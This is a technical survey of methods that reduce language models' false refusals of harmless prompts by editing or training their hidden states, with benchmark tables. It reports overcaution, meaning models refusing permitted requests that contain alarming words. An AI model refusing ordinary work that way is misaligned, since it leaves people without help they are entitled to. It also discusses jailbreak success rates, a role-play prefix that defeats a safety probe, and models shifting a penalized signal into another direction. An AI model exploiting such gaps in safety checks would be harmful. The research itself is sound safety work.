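A penalty on the model's answers requires a list of typical refusals, and it weakens when the model is almost certain to refuse. Developers can avoid both problems by penalizing or editing the hidden state that a request produces before the model writes its first token. Researchers first tried this approach on ordinary classifiers to remove information about social groups, but some of the information remained.

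### Removing group information from a classifier

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to predict labels such as sentiment from tweets while hiding the writer's race, gender or age. They trained a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the attribute from the network's hidden state, but reversed its gradient before passing it to the network. The network therefore learned hidden states that made the adversary fail.

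By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier on its hidden states, and this classifier recovered the attribute well above chance. The network had learned to defeat one particular adversary without removing the information.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection in *Null It Out*. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from finished hidden states. If w is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the method replaces every hidden state h with

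h − (w · h) w

This sets the part of h that points along w to zero, so the classifier's output no longer depends on h. The method then trains another linear classifier on what remains of h, and repeats both steps until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose hidden states consist of two numbers, and texts about one group lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) while texts about another lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the groups, but the product of the two numbers is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. Ravfogel and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender from word vectors after the projection. The layers after an edited one in a deep network are also nonlinear, so they might recover the removed information too.

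### The refusal direction

To find a direction that separates requests the model should refuse from requests it should answer, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model and record the hidden state at the end of each prompt, usually in a middle layer. Subtracting the average harmless state from the average harmful state gives a vector R, the refusal direction. Each prompt's position along R is a single number, and the model is more likely to refuse prompts with a higher number.

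In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted these states for Llama-2-7B. Harmless prompts that sound harmful lay between ordinary harmless prompts and harmful ones.

R captures every average difference between the two sets, including their vocabulary. Harmful requests contain more words like "bomb" and "steal", so R may partly measure how alarming a prompt sounds. A position along R also describes a whole prompt, so *Which Words a Model Fears* isolated the effect of one word by comparing the states of prompts that differed only in that word.

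### Training hidden states towards a target

Dabas and colleagues used R to train models to refuse fewer harmless prompts. Their method, ACTOR, gives each prompt's hidden state h a target:

target = h − α · proj(h) for a harmless prompt

target = h + α · proj(h) for a harmful prompt

Here proj(h) is the part of h that lies along R. The loss is

loss = 1 − cos(h, target)

so training turns the hidden state towards its target. It changes the weights of a single layer and needs no written answers.

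The constant α is small, 0.0015 for Llama-2-7B. A harmless prompt that lies 10 units along R gets a target of 9.985, and one that lies 4 units along gets 3.994. ACTOR recalculates the targets at every step and R at regular intervals, so the small changes add up. The formula always shrinks the distance from zero, so it moves a harmless prompt with a negative position slightly towards refusal.

The size of each shift is proportional to the prompt's position along R. To support this choice, Dabas and colleagues searched for the smallest shift that made the model answer each wrongly refused prompt. The size of this smallest shift correlated with the prompt's position at 0.63. That accounts for only about 40% of the variation, though they call the relationship strong. When they used the same shift for every prompt, the trained model wrote nonsense.

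The training data included 100 harmless prompts that sound harmful, 210 ordinary prompts and some harmful prompts. The table shows how often each model answered harmless prompts, averaged over five benchmarks, and how often it refused the harmful requests in AdvBench.

| Model | Harmless answered, before (%) | After (%) | Harmful refused, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 90.7 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
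| Llama-2-13B | 60.5 | 84.1 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 71.8 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 92.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning with answers written by GPT-4o raised Llama-2-7B to only 81.3%, and the score on harmful requests was the same 99.0%. It took 15 minutes, while ACTOR took four. Scores on general knowledge tests changed by less than 1%.

ACTOR needs very few harmless prompts that sound harmful. With only ten, Llama-2-7B still answered 89.7% of the test prompts. Training on 25 prompts from XSTest raised its score on OR-Bench from 29.5% to 73.1%, almost as much as training on 25 prompts from OR-Bench (73.9%). This suggests that the model learned to refuse less in general, because it can't learn from ten prompts which uses of "kill", "shoot" and many other words are harmless.

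The safety test, AdvBench, would probably not detect such a change, because its requests are openly malicious and a model can keep refusing them even after its threshold has moved. Harmful requests that closely resemble the harmless ones, like the unsafe half of XSTest, would be a harder test, but Dabas and colleagues do not report such a test. They did find that larger values of α quickly made the model less safe.

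### Safety training that spares borderline prompts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, changed the hidden states during safety training by fine-tuning small weight matrices added to a finished chat model. The method mainly aims to make the model resist attempts to get around its safety training, and one part of it limits the false refusals that arise as a side effect of the training.

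The loss has two parts. For harmful requests paired with harmful answers, it pushes the new model's hidden state h′ away from the original model's state h until the two are perpendicular:

erase loss = (1/n) Σ_i w_i · max(0, cos(h_i, h′_i))

A second term penalizes the distance between the old and new states on ordinary conversations and on harmful requests paired with refusals, so the model keeps its existing behavior on them. During training, the weight on the erase loss falls from full to half, while the weight on the second term rises from zero to half.

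The weight w_i protects harmless prompts by reducing the influence of harmful examples that resemble them. Zhang and colleagues average the hidden states of 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which models tend to refuse by mistake. The more similar a harmful example is to this average, the less weight it gets. For example, if a batch had two examples with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, a softmax with temperature 1 would give them weights of 0.35 and 0.65.

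They also insert a short piece of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training data, so the refusal follows more context than the request alone. Kim and Kim move the stock refusal to the end of the answer for a similar reason.

The table compares the original models with the trained ones. False refusals are averages over three benchmarks, and the last two columns give the share of attacks that got a harmful answer.

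| Model | False refusals, before (%) | After (%) | Successful attacks, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.3 | 25.4 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.5 | 21.0 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1 | 14.8 | 18.1 | 17.1 |

Only Llama 3 clearly improved on both safety and false refusals. Mistral became much safer but refused more harmless prompts, and Qwen hardly changed. Mistral's results still compare well with those of six other defences, which reduced attacks on it but raised its false refusals to between 27% and 81%.

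The weighting seems to reduce false refusals more than the added context does. In a separate test on Llama 3, the false refusal rate on OR-Bench after safety training was 74.7% with neither measure, 67.8% with only the added context, 54.6% with only the weighting and 41.7% with both. Attacks on one benchmark succeeded 6.4% of the time with neither measure and 8.2% with both.

The method works on whole examples, so its loss has no term for any particular word. DeShortcut-Align chose its harmless prompts based on individual words but did not act on hidden states.

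### Blocking a concept during training

In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) instead use interpretability tools to find directions in the hidden state that represent an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they set the component of each hidden state along those directions to zero, using the same kind of projection as iterative nullspace projection, so the model has to learn the task without the concept. They then remove the projection and use the model normally.

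The method was tested on three tasks. In one, fine-tuning on narrow examples makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Blocking the concept reduced these answers about tenfold without changing the training data. None of the tasks was about refusal, and no published study appears to have tried the method on false refusals.

To try this, a developer could look for a direction that separates alarming words from neutral ones and block it during safety training. The model would then have to learn when to refuse from the rest of the request. But the rest of "How do I kill my neighbour?" is harmless, so the model might associate the refusal with "neighbour". It also wouldn't learn to combine "kill" with its context, because the alarming part of the word's meaning would be missing from every example.

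### Editing a finished model

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, reduced false refusals without training. They collected 128 harmless prompts that tend to cause refusals, such as those in OR-Bench, and 128 ordinary harmless prompts. The false-refusal vector is the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets.

This vector overlaps with the ordinary refusal direction, so removing it directly also made the model comply with many harmful requests. Wang and colleagues therefore first subtract the shared part. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and v is the false-refusal vector, then

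v′ = v − λ (r · v) r

With r = (1, 0), v = (0.8, 0.6) and λ = 1, this gives v′ = (0, 0.6), which is perpendicular to r. They then remove the component along v′ from every hidden state, which leaves a prompt's position along r unchanged. The edit can be applied while the model runs, but they also show that changing the weights once has the same effect, so the edited model is as fast as the original.

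The table shows how often five models answered harmless prompts from OR-Bench and a hard selection from XSTest, and how often they complied with the harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

| Model | OR-Bench, before → after (%) | XSTest, before → after (%) | Harmful answered, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 5 → 5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 4 → 6 |
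| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 3 → 5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 5 → 5 |

The gains were largest on OR-Bench, which also supplied the prompts for the vector. On a third test, OKTest, two of the five models got one point worse. Safety declined slightly. On a second set of 128 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B's compliance rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, or from two requests to seven.

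Before the edit, Llama-2-7B refused to explain how to kill the lights in a room, and afterwards it answered. It still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. Wang and colleagues explain that with λ = 1, any feature that harmless prompts share with harmful ones can still trigger a refusal. This seriously limits the method for keyword refusals, because the shared feature is often the trigger word. With λ lowered to 0.8, the model answered the fish question but warned that removing the head could harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it answered without the warning. Lowering λ also makes the models comply with more harmful requests, though the rate of increase varies by model.

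The result also depends on the prompts used to build the vector. When Dabas and colleagues reran the method on Llama-2-7B, the model answered 86.4% of harmless prompts with a vector built from OR-Bench and 63.9% with one built from OKTest, compared with 61.5% without the method.

### Scaling down attention heads

*Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* edits individual attention heads while the model runs. It first scores the heads on pairs of requests written by GPT-4o that differ only in their object, such as "How can I kill a process?" and "How can I kill someone?". A head gets a high score if it attends more to "process" in the first request than to "someone" in the second. The method treats the 32 or 64 highest-scoring heads as oversensitive.

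When a new request arrives, the method compares the hidden state of the model's first output token with the average embedding of a list of refusal phrases and with the embedding of the request. If the state is closer to the refusals by more than a set margin, the method multiplies the output of the oversensitive heads by a factor α. It also runs the original model with a strict safety prompt and combines the two sets of next-token scores, y from the edited model and s from the original:

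first token: y − β s

later tokens: y + β (s − y)

The subtraction makes a refusal less likely to start, much like Shi and colleagues' contrastive decoding. The later steps move the answer back towards what the cautious model would write.

The next table compares this method with a rerun of the false-refusal vector from the same study. Safety training had first made the models refuse too much. The share of harmless prompts answered is averaged over five benchmarks.

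| Model | Version | Harmless answered (%) | Harmful refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Safety-trained | 77 | 72 |
| | False-refusal vector | 71 | 78 |
| | Head scaling | 88 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety-trained | 71 | 95 |
| | False-refusal vector | 89 | 93 |
| | Head scaling | 92 | 92 |
| Llama-3-8B | Safety-trained | 80 | 93 |
| | False-refusal vector | 77 | 91 |
| | Head scaling | 95 | 90 |

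Scaling the heads reduced false refusals on all three models but lowered safety by three points on the two larger ones. The false-refusal vector helped on only one model. The comparison may be unfair to the vector, because the rerun also added the ordinary refusal vector to the hidden states, which Wang and colleagues advise against.

The explanation behind the method is weaker than its results. The study calls α a damping factor, but α is −0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.2 for Llama 3, and a negative factor reverses a head's contribution rather than just reducing it. Finding the heads from 60 pairs of requests also worked worse than finding them from two, although a larger sample should give a better estimate. However, repeating the search with different pairs found much the same top 16 heads.

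Scaling the heads alone also had mixed effects on Llama 3, raising the share of XSTest prompts answered from 79% to 92% but lowering the share on OKTest from 85% to 70%. Mixing in the original model's scores raised both shares above their starting values, to 86% on XSTest and 94% on OKTest without the safety prompt, and to 99% and 96% with it. In one example, the prompt was a request to explain why Islam is an ideology of conquest that incites hatred. The safety-trained model rejected the premise, but with the heads scaled it wrote hostile claims about Muslims. Adding the scores from the safety prompt restored the rejection.

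The study also found that attention to the verb was about the same in harmful requests, ordinary requests and harmless requests that sound harmful. *Which Words a Model Fears* likewise found that alarming words get no extra attention.

In the study, retraining Qwen2.5-7B with OR-Bench prompts in place of some ordinary instructions raised the share of OR-Bench prompts it answered from 34% to 76%. The edit raised it to 87% without retraining. Better training data can therefore provide much of the benefit, at least on prompts of the same kind.

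### An illustrative penalty on the shift a word causes

None of these methods penalizes the effect of a trigger word. The following penalty would, and it is an illustration with invented numbers.

Let d be the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and let h(x) be the hidden state at the end of request x in some middle layer. For a harmless request x with a trigger word, x′ is the same request with a neutral word in its place. The shift that the word causes is d · h(x) − d · h(x′), and the loss is

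total loss = task loss + β Σ_{harmless x} max(0, d · h(x) − d · h(x′))² + γ Σ_{harmful x} (d · h(x) − d · h₀(x))²

The first penalty applies only when a word moves a harmless request towards refusal, not away from it. As with the penalty on log probabilities, training holds h(x′) fixed. The second penalty keeps harmful requests at their position in the original model, h₀, to guard against the spread from harmless to toxic texts that Garg and colleagues saw.

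Suppose that the model refuses any request whose position along d is above 3, and that β = 0.1.

| Harmless request | Replacement | Position | Position of copy | Shift | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | stop | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.23 |
| Where can I shoot a good photo? | take | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Which cleaners give off chlorine gas by accident? | bad fumes | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

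If training removed the shifts completely, the model would answer the first two requests. It would still refuse the third, because its position would only fall to 4.1. The rest of that request causes the refusal, so a penalty on words would have little effect. ACTOR would lower all three positions, whichever words were responsible. A developer could use ACTOR for refusals that depend on the whole request and the word penalty for keyword refusals.

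The penalty on the position along d will probably stay strong for models that refuse almost everything, unlike the penalty on log probabilities. For a prompt with Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rates, 93% with the trigger word and 65% without it, the penalty on log probabilities is only 0.13, whereas a penalty on log odds would be 3.9. The advantage of using d depends on the position along d behaving more like log odds, which seems likely but needs checking.

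A penalty on an early layer of Qwen3.5-4B would have little to reduce, because a word's push towards refusal arises mostly in the second half of the model. Similarly, Dabas and colleagues found that ACTOR left Llama-2-7B's compliance at about 61% when they applied it to an early or late layer.

### Does the hidden state avoid the faithfulness problem?

A penalty on attributions assumes that a smaller attribution means less reliance, which may not hold. A penalty on the hidden state is less open to this objection, because later layers compute the answer from that state. *Which Words a Model Fears* also provides causal evidence for the refusal direction, since pushing the hidden state along it changed the refusal rate.

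That evidence comes from models before any such training. A trained model could carry the word's effect in another direction. Suppose the later layers compute a refusal score of d · h + 0.5 (e · h), where d is the penalized direction and e is a second direction. Before training, "kill" moves the state by 3.5 along d and 1 along e, which adds 4.0 to the score. After training, it moves the state by 0 along d and 4 along e. The penalty is now zero, but the word still adds 2.0 to the score. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary missed the remaining information for the same reason.

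Developers can make it harder for a model to avoid the penalty by representing refusal in a different direction. ACTOR trains one layer and freezes the others, so later layers can't learn to read refusal from a new direction, although they may already use more than one. It also recalculates the refusal direction, R, as the model changes. A developer could penalize several directions at once, but each additional one removes more of what the model needs to recognize harmful requests.

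The reliable check is still to swap the trigger word in new prompts and count refusals in sampled answers. None of the four studies on false refusal reports this test. Their models do refuse less, so the methods changed behaviour and not only an internal measurement. But the same result would appear if a model refused less often in general and still relied on "kill" as much as before.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

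A model may refuse a harmless request because it represents the request as harmful, or it may represent the request correctly and refuse anyway. Lowering the request's position along the refusal direction suits the second case. In the first case, the model would answer a request that it still represents as harmful, and it would probably also answer some requests that really are harmful.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the distinction by identifying a harmfulness direction that differs from the refusal direction. Moving the hidden state along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Moving it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgment of whether the instruction was harmful. They also used the harmfulness signal as a safety check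 that can reduce false refusals.

Other evidence seems to point the other way. Before designing their training method, Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones by their hidden states. The probes did this very accurately but labelled most OR-Bench prompts as harmful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can't effectively tell falsely refused prompts from malicious ones. But the probes' training data had no harmless prompts with alarming words, so the probes may just have learned to detect those words.

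A probe does much better when it is trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* reports an AUC of 98.2 for such a probe in the best layers of Llama 3. The hidden state therefore contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of request, although part of the score may come from differences in style between the benchmarks.

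A developer could use such a probe to decide which refused prompts are harmless, and apply the penalty only to those. This would avoid labelling them by hand, but the training would then depend on the probe's accuracy. When the same study put a role-play text in front of each test prompt, the probe's AUC fell to 43.1, worse than guessing.
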